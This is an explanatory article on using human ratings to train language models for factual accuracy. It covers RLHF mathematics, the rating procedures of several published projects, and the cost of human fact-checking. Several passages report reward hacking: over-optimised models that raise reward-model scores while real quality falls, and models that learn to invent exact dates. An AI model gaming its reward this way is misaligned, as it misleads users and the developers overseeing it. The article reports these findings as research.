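# Training language models for factual accuracy with human ratings: cost, coverage and limits compared with automatically checkable rewards

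## What is human-rated training for factual accuracy?

Human-rated training for factual accuracy is a method for reducing the number of false statements a language model makes. People judge whether the model's answers are accurate, and the developer then trains the model to produce more answers like the ones the raters approved. The method is a type of human-rated fine-tuning, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train an existing model further to raise a reward, a number that comes from people's judgements. OpenAI and Anthropic used RLHF to turn raw text predictors into the assistants ChatGPT and Claude.

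### Why text prediction produces falsehoods

In pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, the developer runs the model over a very large body of writing and adjusts its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to whichever token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. To write an answer, the model draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. No step in this procedure checks the result against the facts. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model can be perfectly calibrated about the next token, meaning that its probabilities match real frequencies, and still give a false statement a high probability because it is a plausible continuation. The training objective also makes no distinction between a serious error, such as inventing a fact, and a minor one, such as picking the wrong synonym,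 as Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues observed in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020).

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

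Birthdays are a good example because they follow no pattern. The name of a country's capital appears often in the training text, but an ordinary person's birthday may appear once or never, and the 364 wrong dates are as plausible as the right one. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved that, in a simplified setting, a pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should give false answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions, even if the training text contains no errors. The bound applies only to pretraining. Later training can push a model's hallucination rate below it, for instance by teaching abstention, which means declining to answer or admitting ignorance.

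### From ratings to a trained model

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) described an early version of human-rated fine-tuning for language models, in which people picked the best of four answers to the same input. Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) then applied it to general requests, turning OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Descriptions of the method usually follow their procedure.

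Human-rated training starts with a model that can already answer requests in a sensible form. To produce one, a team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, the model produced four to nine answers and a contractor ranked them from best to worst. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so one careful reading of a prompt produces a lot of data.

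A developer could instead ask for ratings, such as a score from 1 to 5 for each answer. Rankings are more common for training, according to Lambert's online textbook chapter *Preference Data*. The developer can still turn ratings into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated answer with a lower-rated one.

People cannot read every answer that a model writes during training, so the developer builds a stand-in. The reward model is a second model that learns from the human judgements to predict the score people would give an answer. It is typically a copy of a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of token probabilities. The link between these numbers and the human choices is a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

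$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives a 73% chance that a person picks A. A difference of 3 would give 95%, and equal scores give 50%. To train the reward model, the developer penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. In the first example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. Training shifts the two scores more when the person picked B.

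Only the difference between scores enters the formula. Adding ten to both would change nothing, so a score has no meaning by itself, and a high score does not mean that an answer is true. Lambert makes the same point about the comparison data, where the chosen answer is often just the better of those shown and all of them may be wrong. A reward model can, however, predict raters' choices well. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this at Anthropic and found that reward models trained on helpfulness comparisons predicted how often raters would prefer one answer to another with percentages close to the real ones.

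In the last stage the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts here and needed no human labels for them. The training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \; - \; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

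where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the starting point. The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty: $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and the developer sets $\beta$ to decide how much that movement costs. In practice the program subtracts $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from the score of each answer. Take an answer with a score of 1.5 that the new model is 20 times as likely to write as the old one. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the answer counts for 1.2.

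Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to stop the model from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. They also tested weaker penalties, which allow more optimisation. Human labellers judged that light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation the summaries got worse while their predicted scores stayed high, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure.

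### Best-of-n sampling and direct preference optimisation

A developer can also use a reward model without further training the language model. In best-of-n sampling, the language model draws n answers to the same question, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) tested this in *WebGPT* with 4, 16 and 64 answers from a version of GPT-3 that could search the web. People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. With reinforcement learning against the same kind of reward model instead, the figure was 58%. Adding reinforcement learning to best-of-n brought no significant benefit.

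The method uses more computation each time because the model must write 64 answers to deliver one. Nakano and colleagues suspected that part of the advantage came from visiting many more web pages over 64 attempts than in one. Choosing among the answers also can't correct an error they all share, such as the same false date.

Direct preference optimisation (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removes the separate reward model by rewriting the objective above so that the language model's own probabilities, relative to those of the starting model, serve as the score. The developer then trains the model directly on the human comparisons, without reinforcement learning, raising the probability of each preferred answer and lowering that of the rejected one.

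### Three sources of reward

The same mathematics applies when software makes the judgement instead of a person. For factual accuracy, there are two main ways to do this. A fixed program can compare the model's answer with a reference answer that the developer knows to be correct. This gives an automatically checkable reward, which many papers call a verifiable reward. Or the developer can use an automated fact-checker, which is a language model, usually with a search tool, that splits an answer into claims and judges each against evidence.

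Two requests to the same model illustrate the differences. The first is "What is the capital of Australia?", and the model replies "Sydney". The second asks for a short biography of Marie Curie, and the model writes that she was born in Kraków in 1867 and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and in Chemistry in 1911. Everything in the biography is right except the birthplace, which was Warsaw.

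| Source of the reward | Capital of Australia: "Sydney" | Biography of Marie Curie |
|---|---|---|
| A person | The rater knows or looks up the capital, Canberra, and marks the answer wrong. | The rater checks the biography against sources. A rater who catches the birthplace marks an error, or ranks the text below a version without it. |
| A program with a reference answer | The program compares "Sydney" with the stored "Canberra" and gives 0. | No single stored text is the correct biography, so the program has nothing to match. |
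| An automated fact-checker | The checker searches, finds that the capital is Canberra and gives 0. | The checker extracts four claims (birthplace, birth year, two prizes), finds support for three and gives 0.75. |

The 0.75 in the last cell is the biography's factual precision, the share of its claims that the evidence supports. Each of the four claims is an atomic claim, a short statement containing one piece of information that a checker can test separately. "Supported" means that the evidence the checker consulted backs the claim, but the claim may still be false. If the search had found a web page that wrongly placed Curie's birth in Kraków, the biography would have scored 1.0.

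For short questions, the program is the cheapest way to check answers once somebody has written the reference answers. SimpleQA, a collection of 4,326 such questions, includes one about the years in which the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president. Kalai and colleagues used it as a test in their 2026 work, but the same mark of right or wrong could serve as a reward. For the program to check the biography, a developer would have to break the request into questions like "Where was Marie Curie born?", and the model would no longer have to choose which facts to include.

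The same training algorithm can also use judgements from people or from automatic checks. Lambert describes preference data made without human comparisons. In mathematics, a developer can label a solution with the correct result as preferred and one with an incorrect result as rejected, then train on the pair as if a rater had chosen between them.

### Rating for truth and rating for preference

Human raters can judge whether the statements in an answer are true, which requires them to consult evidence or know the subject. They can also judge which of two answers is better overall, weighing truth against clarity, completeness, length and tone. The training pipeline works equally well with either kind of judgement, and the reward model learns to predict whichever kind the raters provide.

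Most of the human feedback that developers have described in print is of the second kind, even in projects where truthfulness was a goal. Nakano and colleagues made their model quote its sources so that labellers could judge factual accuracy without doing their own research. The labellers could record several separate annotations, but only the overall verdict (better, worse or equally good) was used in training. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors note whether an answer contained a hallucination, but used those notes to evaluate the model rather than to train it. When helpfulness to the user conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, labellers put helpfulness first in the training data, but were asked to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

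At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. As the researchers expected, the workers did little fact-checking. They often preferred answers with web addresses that led nowhere, even though such falsehoods are very easy to expose. The reward models had a similar flaw. In one test, they scored a fluent but false explanation of how US presidential elections work far higher than a reply that admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. The explanation gave the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win; the total is 538. A researcher had written the explanation, and Bai and colleagues thought the mistake might be partly due to its difference from the model-written answers in the training data. Even so, they suspected that other techniques might teach honesty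 more efficiently than human feedback alone.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how much factual errors affect people's overall ratings of a text. One group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in 900 texts, and a different group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by their own criteria. Refusals to answer lowered the overall score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Training on such scores would therefore encourage a model to answer much more than it would encourage accuracy, which is a problem when the model cannot answer the question. However, the texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 2023 models, and people who ask a direct factual question may well penalize a wrong answer more.

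Asking raters directly about truth helps less than one might hope. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed the models to write either confidently or hesitantly, then compared the crowdworkers' error marks with the researchers' own, more careful ones. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the text sounded confident. Confident texts also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and rated quality.

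Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the human feedback used to train today's models concerns factual accuracy. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and notes that as of 2026 nobody has released an open model with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

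## How do raters judge whether an answer is true?

Raters judge whether an answer is true by comparing it with their own knowledge, a quotation that comes with the answer, or an outside source such as Wikipedia. Depending on the procedure, they give a single verdict on a whole answer, one claim, or a few marked words. The examples in this section date from 2021 to 2023, when OpenAI, DeepMind and several university groups described their rating work in detail.

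### One ranking for the whole answer

Ouyang and colleagues used the coarsest procedure when they trained InstructGPT. A labeller read a user's request and judged the model's answers one at a time. The labeller scored each answer from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction, gave harmful advice or contained a hallucination. The labeller then saw all the answers together and ranked them from best to worst, with ties for answers of similar quality.

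Ouyang and colleagues used the hallucination question only to measure invented details in closed-domain tasks, such as summarising an article, where the answer should contain only information from the text the user supplied. A labeller can check a summary by comparing it with the article. For a question like "Who built the Statue of Liberty?", the labeller has no such text to compare with, and the excerpt OpenAI published from its labelling instructions contains no procedure for looking up facts. The excerpt defines a truthful answer as one that is accurate and does not mislead. In one of its examples, a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. The answer should reject the premise, and replying that the matter is unclear would count as misleading.

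That excerpt comes from the instructions for the final evaluation, in which labellers put truthfulness and harmlessness first. But they were to rank a slightly less truthful or harmless answer higher if it was much more helpful and the task was not in a high-stakes area such as medicine, law or loan applications. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

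The training labels put helpfulness first, so readers who take the published excerpt as a description of the training data will overestimate how much truth counted. Ouyang and colleagues explained that putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in training would involve teaching the model to refuse some requests. The right amount of refusal depends on the application, and they feared that the model might start refusing innocuous requests too.

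To train the reward model, the developers split the rankings into pairs, which left out ties and the labellers' reasons. A labeller might prefer one biography of Marie Curie because the other gives the wrong birthplace, and one description of Canberra because the other rambles. The training data records both judgements in the same way, as a preferred text and a rejected one. The reward model can learn to favour accuracy only if labellers prefer accurate answers often enough across thousands of pairs and the model can distinguish accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

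### Checking an answer against its own quotations

WebGPT's labellers could also read the web passages the model quoted as references. The browsing software accepted a quotation only if it found the same text on the current page, so the model could not make one up.

Nakano and colleagues designed a long procedure for comparing two such answers. The labeller first read the question and could flag it as nonsensical or unsuitable. Next, the labeller read one answer, rated how trustworthy its references were, and marked how much support each claim had and whether it was relevant. After doing the same for the other answer, the labeller compared the two on several points, including the amount of unsupported information and coherence, using a five-step scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Finally, the labeller compared their overall usefulness on the same scale.

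Nakano and colleagues counted a claim as supported if a reliable reference backed it up or if it was common knowledge. For the final rating, they asked labellers to use their best judgement but gave them a rough order of priorities: unsupported information first, then whether the answer dealt with the core question, with additional helpful information, coherence and irrelevant material lower down. Factual support therefore ranked above helpfulness in this project's training data, the reverse of the order for InstructGPT.

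The developers did not train the model on most of this detail. For most of the project, labellers had to complete the full procedure in only 10% of comparisons, and in the rest they could skip everything except the final rating. The developers merged "much better" with "better" before training, which lost some information from that rating too. They treated a tie as a 50% chance of each answer winning. They also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other annotations alongside the final rating, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy on comparisons not used in training. This may be partly because labellers had skipped some of the optional annotations.

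DeepMind's GopherCite gave raters less to do and used more of what they recorded. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) described the system in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. It answered each question with a claim and a word-for-word quotation from a page that Google Search had returned. Raters saw two such answers side by side, each with the title of the quoted page but not its web address. The researchers told raters not to search for anything and to assume that Wikipedia is always correct. They also warned that the model might be lying, but promised that the quotations were genuine.

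The rater then decided whether to tick two boxes for each answer:

- **Plausible** meant that the claim was a reasonable, on-topic reply to the question.
- **Supported** meant that the quotation was "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". A rater who happened to know that the claim was false had to leave this box empty.

If only one answer had both ticks, raters were told to prefer it. Otherwise they could choose either, though the instructions favoured helpful answers, natural English and short quotations. Raters also had to justify each choice in at least seven words.

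A true answer could fail this test. Asked for a West Yorkshire town on the River Aire with a rugby league team, GopherCite correctly answered "Castleford" and quoted a sentence about the town's team, the Castleford Tigers. The answer was rated plausible but not supported, presumably because the quotation mentions neither the county nor the river.

A false answer could also pass if some page stated the falsehood convincingly. Menick and colleagues acknowledged that an answer can be "supported" without being true, for example when the quoted page describes a fictional world. They also found that the model could pick misleading quotations from authoritative sources. WebGPT's labellers could mark down an unreliable reference, but GopherCite's raters had to judge from only the page title and the quotation, which the system took from whatever pages the search engine returned.

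Menick and colleagues selected raters by testing how closely they agreed with the researchers. The researchers rated 20 comparisons and gave the same 20 to 100 crowdworkers in the UK, all with a university degree and English as their first language. To pass, a worker had to match the researchers on at least 85% of the plausible and supported labels and on at least 85% of the preferences, leaving out ties. In the first round 24 people passed. Three more rounds brought the pool to 113, and all the training data came from this group. The test selected people who applied the two definitions as the researchers did, but it didn't measure whether they could spot a false claim without a quotation.

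Menick and colleagues first used the ratings to select about 5,000 answers with both ticks, and trained the model to imitate only those. They then trained a reward model on 33,242 comparisons to predict which answer the rater preferred and whether each answer had earned both ticks. About 5,800 of these comparisons came from FEVER, a collection of claims that people had checked against Wikipedia. They added them to make the reward model better at judging whether evidence supports a claim.

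The reward model predicted the rater's judgement from the same question, claim and quotation that the rater had read. The developers could also use its score to decide when the system should abstain, by replacing any answer that scored below a chosen threshold with "I don't know". The main loss of information came from combining the two boxes into a single yes or no, because an off-topic answer with a good quotation and a sensible answer with a useless one both counted as "no".

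### Checking every claim separately

A single "supported" box works for a short answer like "Castleford" but not for a biography, where one wrong date would make the whole text unsupported. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FACTSCORE* that sentences in ChatGPT's biographies contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore had people check each piece separately, and used the results to evaluate models, not to train them.

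They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT made a first attempt at splitting each sentence into atomic claims, and human annotators revised the result, splitting claims further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. A second group then did the checking. These were freelancers with fact-checking experience who had passed a two-hour qualification test. They searched Wikipedia and gave each claim one of three labels:

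- **Supported:** Wikipedia shows that the claim is definitely correct. The checker also selected the sentence that proved it.
- **Not supported:** Wikipedia contradicts the claim or has no evidence for it.
- **Irrelevant:** the claim has no bearing on the request and should go, whether or not it is true.

Checkers could not rely on other sources or on their own knowledge. They also had to read each claim in context. If a sentence states that Marie Curie won the chemistry prize while she was at the Sorbonne, the claim that she was at the Sorbonne counts as supported only if she was there when she won. Half-truths were also marked "not supported", such as the claim that Elizabeth Taylor and Richard Burton divorced in a biography that never mentions that they remarried.

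The factual precision of an answer $y$ is then

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

where $A_y$ is the list of atomic claims in the answer, $|A_y|$ is their number, and $C$ is the source the checkers consult, in this case Wikipedia. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the requests that it answers, leaving out those where it abstains.

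Min and colleagues gave the example of a sentence that lists three Philippine television shows in which the singer Ylona Garcia supposedly appeared. The sentence contains eight atomic claims.

| Atomic claim (reworded) | Label |
|---|---|
| Garcia has been on several television shows | Supported |
| One of these was *ASAP* | Supported |
| The letters stand for All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party | Supported |
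| *ASAP* is a television show | Supported |
| Garcia was in *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* | Not supported |
| *Wansapanataym Presents* is a television show | Irrelevant |
| Garcia was in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | Not supported |
| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a television show | Irrelevant |

The two irrelevant claims may well be true, but if Garcia was not in those programmes, details about what kind of programmes they are do not belong in a biography of her.

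Four of the eight claims are supported, so the factual precision is 4/8, or 0.5. This total includes the two irrelevant claims; without them, the precision would be 4/6, or 0.67. The published totals show that irrelevant claims count. On average, 50.0% of ChatGPT's results were supported claims, 27.5% were unsupported, 8.3% were irrelevant and 14.2% were abstentions. Dividing 50.0 by the 85.8 left after abstentions gives 58.3%, the score that Min and colleagues reported. Excluding irrelevant claims would have given 64.5%.

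The example also shows that the measure gives every claim the same weight, so spelling out an abbreviation counts as much as getting a fact about Garcia's career right. Each doubtful programme lowers the sentence's score twice, once for Garcia's appearance and once for the irrelevant claim that depends on it. A sentence that mentioned only *ASAP* would have scored 1.0. Min and colleagues pointed out that the score measures only precision, so a model can raise it by giving fewer facts or by abstaining more often. This is tolerable in an evaluation if readers know about it, but using the score as a reward would encourage a model to write short answers full of safe facts, unless the developer also rewarded completeness.

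An unsupported claim may still be true. Min and colleagues took 30 of ChatGPT's claims about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support and looked for evidence elsewhere on the web. They found evidence for three. One concerned a memoir by Hibo Wardere, which Google Books listed but Wikipedia did not mention.

A developer could use $f(y)$ as a reward, since it scores each answer between 0 and 1. But ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 claims each, so a reward model or an automated fact-checker would have to replace the human checkers during training. If the model received only the final fraction, training would still lose the most useful part of the labels, which is where the errors are.

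### Marking errors in the text

A developer can keep that information by rewarding the model separately for each part of an answer. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, using a small language model that answered questions from supplied Wikipedia passages. Unlike FActScore, their procedure was for training, though they also used it for evaluation.

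A worker saw the question, the passages, a human-written answer and the model's answer. The worker marked any part of the model's answer that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and any part that the passages contradicted or did not confirm. The worker could use only the passages to check whether the answer was supported. The worker also marked information in the passages that the answer should have included, then rewrote the answer to correct every problem. The work was done by 15 people chosen from about 70 who had submitted a trial task.

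Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each of the three kinds of error. The one for facts reads the question, the passages and the answer, and gives each sentence +1 if it predicts no factual error and −1 if it predicts one. The relevance model does the same for parts of sentences, and the completeness model scores the answer as a whole. During reinforcement learning, the reward for the token at position $t$ is

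$$r_t = \sum_k w_k R_k(t) \; - \; \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

$R_k(t)$ is the score from reward model $k$ if a stretch of text it judges ends at token $t$, and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_k$ sets how much that kind of error counts, and Wu and colleagues used 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for each of the others. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, applied to the token $a_t$ given the preceding text $s_t$.

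In one illustration of sentence-level rewards, a model is asked whether water boils more quickly at high altitudes. The first sentence of its answer wrongly states that water takes longer to boil there, and the second correctly states that it boils at a lower temperature. The factual rewards are −0.5 at the end of the first sentence and +0.5 at the end of the second. A conventional reward model would give a single score at the end of the answer, −0.35 in this example, and the training algorithm would have to determine which words had caused it.

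The reward still omits some of the detail in the workers' marks. Two workers who found the same error often disagreed about exactly where it began and ended, so Wu and colleagues reduced the factual marks to one label per sentence. A sentence with a single wrong year therefore gets the same −1 as one that is entirely invented. Wu and colleagues used the workers' rewritten answers to build training data for the completeness model, but the factual reward does not indicate what the correct year was. Workers did not check the facts in passages they had marked as irrelevant, so the researchers left sentences with only such marks out of the factual model's training data to keep it from learning to treat them as accurate.

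The factual reward model also made mistakes. It agreed with the human label on 77.8% of sentences, a modest improvement over always predicting "no error", which would have been right about as often as sentences in its training data had no factual error (about 68%). Many of its mistakes were on sentences that heavily paraphrased the source. It did better on the part of the text that directly answered the question, which contained more than 80% of the factual errors that workers marked. The model caught more than 80% of those errors.

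Wu and colleagues also had the same workers compare whole answers in the conventional way. The workers considered all the errors they could find, but recorded only which answer they preferred. A reward model trained on these choices predicted 57.2% of the preferences in a test, where guessing would give 50%. The completeness model, which also predicted the better of two answers, reached 70.9%. Wu and colleagues took this as a sign that overall judgements of long answers are more ambiguous than judgements of one specific fault. The comparison is not quite fair, because software built the completeness pairs by measuring how much each answer overlapped with the corrected version, and such pairs are probably more consistent than human preferences.

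This procedure also relied on evidence collected in advance. The questions came from an existing dataset, ASQA, which supplied relevant Wikipedia text, so workers could check an answer by reading a few passages. If a model answers from memory, raters must search for evidence on every claim before they can mark errors, as the fact-checkers for FActScore did.

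## What does human fact-checking cost?

In 2023, Min and colleagues paid fact-checkers about $4 to check each short biography claim by claim. At that price a developer can afford to test a model, but not to have people judge every answer it writes during training. Developers therefore pay people to rate a small share of answers and train a reward model on their ratings. By 2026, AI companies were using tens of thousands of contractors and paying some experts $100 an hour or more. Most of the recent figures cover rating in general, of which fact-checking is only a part.

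### The price of one checked answer

Min and colleagues hired freelancers through Upwork at $15 to $25 an hour. The three systems, each asked to write about 183 people, refused some requests and produced 505 biographies. These averaged 26 to 41 claims, depending on the system. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) puts the total cost of checking them at about $2,000 and the time at about nine minutes per biography. That is roughly 12 cents and 16 seconds per claim.

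Sixteen seconds is very fast for checking a fact, but the task was unusually easy. Everyone in the sample had a Wikipedia page, and the checkers consulted only Wikipedia. They also received the three systems' biographies of each person together to save time, since a checker who has just read someone's Wikipedia page can check a second biography much faster than the first.

Checking against the whole web takes longer. Crowdworkers in a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), rated about 25 sentences an hour. At that speed, checking a ChatGPT biography, which averages eight sentences, would take about 19 minutes. Longer answers also cost more to check. GPT-4's biographies contained about 61 claims each, by an automated count, so checking one at 12 cents per claim would have cost about $7.

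Even testing becomes expensive when there are many models. Min and colleagues used software to score 6,500 biographies, 500 from each of 12 models and 500 from human writers, and estimated that human scoring would have cost $26,000. (Their conclusion gives $65,000, but $26,000 matches the rate of $4 per biography.) Nakano and colleagues, who developed WebGPT at OpenAI, also called human evaluations "noisy and expensive", used them sparingly, and put less effort into tuning their two smaller models.

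### The hours behind WebGPT

WebGPT shows how much human work a whole training project can need, because Nakano and colleagues published both the amount of data and the time per item. Contractors produced 6,209 demonstrations, in which a person used the browsing software to research and answer a question, and 21,548 comparisons of two answers. A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, which adds up to about 1,550 hours of demonstrations and 3,590 hours of comparisons. Together, that is more than two and a half years of full-time work for one person.

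Nakano and colleagues did not report the hourly pay. At the $15 to $25 an hour that FActScore's checkers earned, the 5,140 hours would have cost between $77,000 and $129,000, before any fees to the companies that supplied the workers. That total covers both the comparisons that trained the final reward models, about 16,000, and the other 5,500, which the developers kept for evaluation.

Fact-checking was only part of the work, since labellers relied on the model's references and could usually skip marking individual claims. In ten minutes, a labeller gave one overall verdict on two answers with their evidence attached. Nakano and colleagues wrote that judging accuracy without references often requires expertise, even if the rater has a search engine.

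The project used 56 contractors, most with at least an undergraduate degree, and five of them supplied about half of the data. Experienced workers need less supervision, but the reward model then learns largely from those five people's judgement, including their blind spots.

### Why people cannot rate every answer

Reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than a test does. For example, if a model writes eight answers to each of 64 questions at every step, a run of 1,000 steps produces 512,000 answers. If each answer were a short biography that cost $4 and took nine minutes to check, the developer would pay about $2 million for 76,800 hours of work.

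Human checking would also slow down training. The model writes each new set of answers after learning from the last one, so the checkers can't start on step two until they have finished step one. One hundred people working at once would need 46 minutes to check the 512 answers in each step, and 96 eight-hour days to check the whole run. The computers would be idle for most of that time.

The developer could instead pay people $80,000 to check 20,000 answers in advance, which would take 3,000 hours, and use their ratings to train a reward model. The reward model would then score all 512,000 answers without further human labour. This would cost about 4% as much, but no person would check the answers that the language model learns from during the run.

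A reward model that receives only the question and the answer cannot check the answer against a source. It can mark down a biography that places Marie Curie's birth in Kraków if it learned the right city from pretraining or from the rated examples. For a less famous person, it may have to judge by style alone, such as whether the answer is vague or full of exact dates. The developer can give the reward model evidence to read, as DeepMind did with GopherCite's quotations, but then a person or a system must find evidence for every answer in the training run.

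The reward model's mistakes also do more damage than a human checker's. A checker who misreads a date gives one answer the wrong score. If the reward model has learned that exact dates are a sign of accuracy, it will overrate every answer with invented dates, and training will teach the language model to invent more of them. This is a form of reward hacking. The penalty for moving away from the starting model reduces it but doesn't correct the reward model's scores.

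Developers can get more comparisons from each checked answer by pairing it with several others to the same question. For training, Tian and colleagues used 2,880 biographies, ten for each of 288 people. Ten scored answers to one question make 45 pairs, so the set could yield almost 13,000 comparisons, minus ties. Software scored the biographies, but at $4 and nine minutes per biography, people could have done it for about $11,500 in 432 hours. WebGPT's labellers needed about 2,200 hours to make the same number of comparisons. The 13,000 pairs contain less information than 13,000 comparisons of fresh answers, because each biography appears in nine of them.

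### Paying for second opinions and new ratings

The $80,000 estimate assumes that one person checks each answer once. Raters make mistakes, so developers often pay several people to make the same judgement. Jain and colleagues used an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. The majority verdict was right more often than a single rater, but it required 5.5 times as much rating. Min and colleagues assigned a second checker to only 10% of the tasks. This was enough to measure how often checkers agreed (on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on the system), but it left most individual errors uncorrected.

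Ratings also go out of date. Lambert explains that preference data works best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, because each model has its own patterns of writing. After some training, a model may have stopped making the errors that raters marked in the first batch and started making others that the reward model was not trained on. Developers then need people to rate new answers. Meta collected data in 14 stages for its 2023 model Llama 2.

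The table extends the illustration to these cases, still at $4 and nine minutes per check.

| What people check | Number of checks | Cost | Hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20,000 answers, one checker each | 20,000 | $80,000 | 3,000 |
| 20,000 answers, three checkers each | 60,000 | $240,000 | 9,000 |
| The same, repeated with new answers in four rounds | 240,000 | $960,000 | 36,000 |
| All 512,000 answers, one checker each | 512,000 | $2,048,000 | 76,800 |

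With three checkers and four rounds, the reward model costs nearly half as much as checking every answer once. A developer could reduce that cost by collecting smaller batches after the first round or by sending only doubtful answers to a second checker.

Actual contracts for general preference data are in the same range. Lambert puts a small one at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks. The buyer and supplier settle the instructions in the first weeks, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of those early batches. By week four or five, the new data should be visibly improving the model. A team whose training software isn't ready by then still has to accept the remaining batches, even though the rated answers come from a model it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on data they never use in a final model.

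Having the money does not guarantee access to human raters. According to Lambert, suppliers favour large or well-known customers, and buyers must book raters for mathematics and programming weeks ahead. Many newcomers use no human data and rely instead on judgements from other models or a ready-made reward model.

### Pay and workforce in 2026

The FActScore and WebGPT figures come from work that was at least partly fact-checking. The pay figures for 2026 cover a much wider range of jobs, including writing prompts, rating style, testing software agents and designing exams for models. They indicate what a developer would have to pay a qualified fact-checker, but not how long a check takes or how much of the work concerns accuracy.

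On 5 December 2026, the *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* page on the job board AITraining.jobs listed a median advertised rate of $50 an hour, based on 3,262 rates from 49 platforms. Typical pay ranged from $35 to $150. The site's *AI Training Rate Card* listed very different rates for similar work. For roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, they ranged from $24 an hour on the lowest-paying platform to $300 on the highest-paying. Advertised rates do not show how many hours of work a successful applicant gets.

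Specialists can earn more. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reported that platforms such as Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, were recruiting professionals at $100 an hour or more. Recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour, according to *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026).

The table below shows the illustration's costs at these wages, assuming a check still takes nine minutes. The first row uses the middle of FActScore's pay range, and the costs include only wages.

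| Hourly pay | One nine-minute check | 20,000 checks |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $20 | $3.00 | $60,000 |
| $50 | $7.50 | $150,000 |
| $100 | $15.00 | $300,000 |
| $400 | $60.00 | $1,200,000 |

The estimate in the last row is probably too low, because a lawyer who has to read a statute or judgment to check an answer will need more than nine minutes. Experts are worth their price only where a careful person with a search engine would get the answer wrong, so there is no need to pay a physicist $100 an hour to check where Marie Curie was born.

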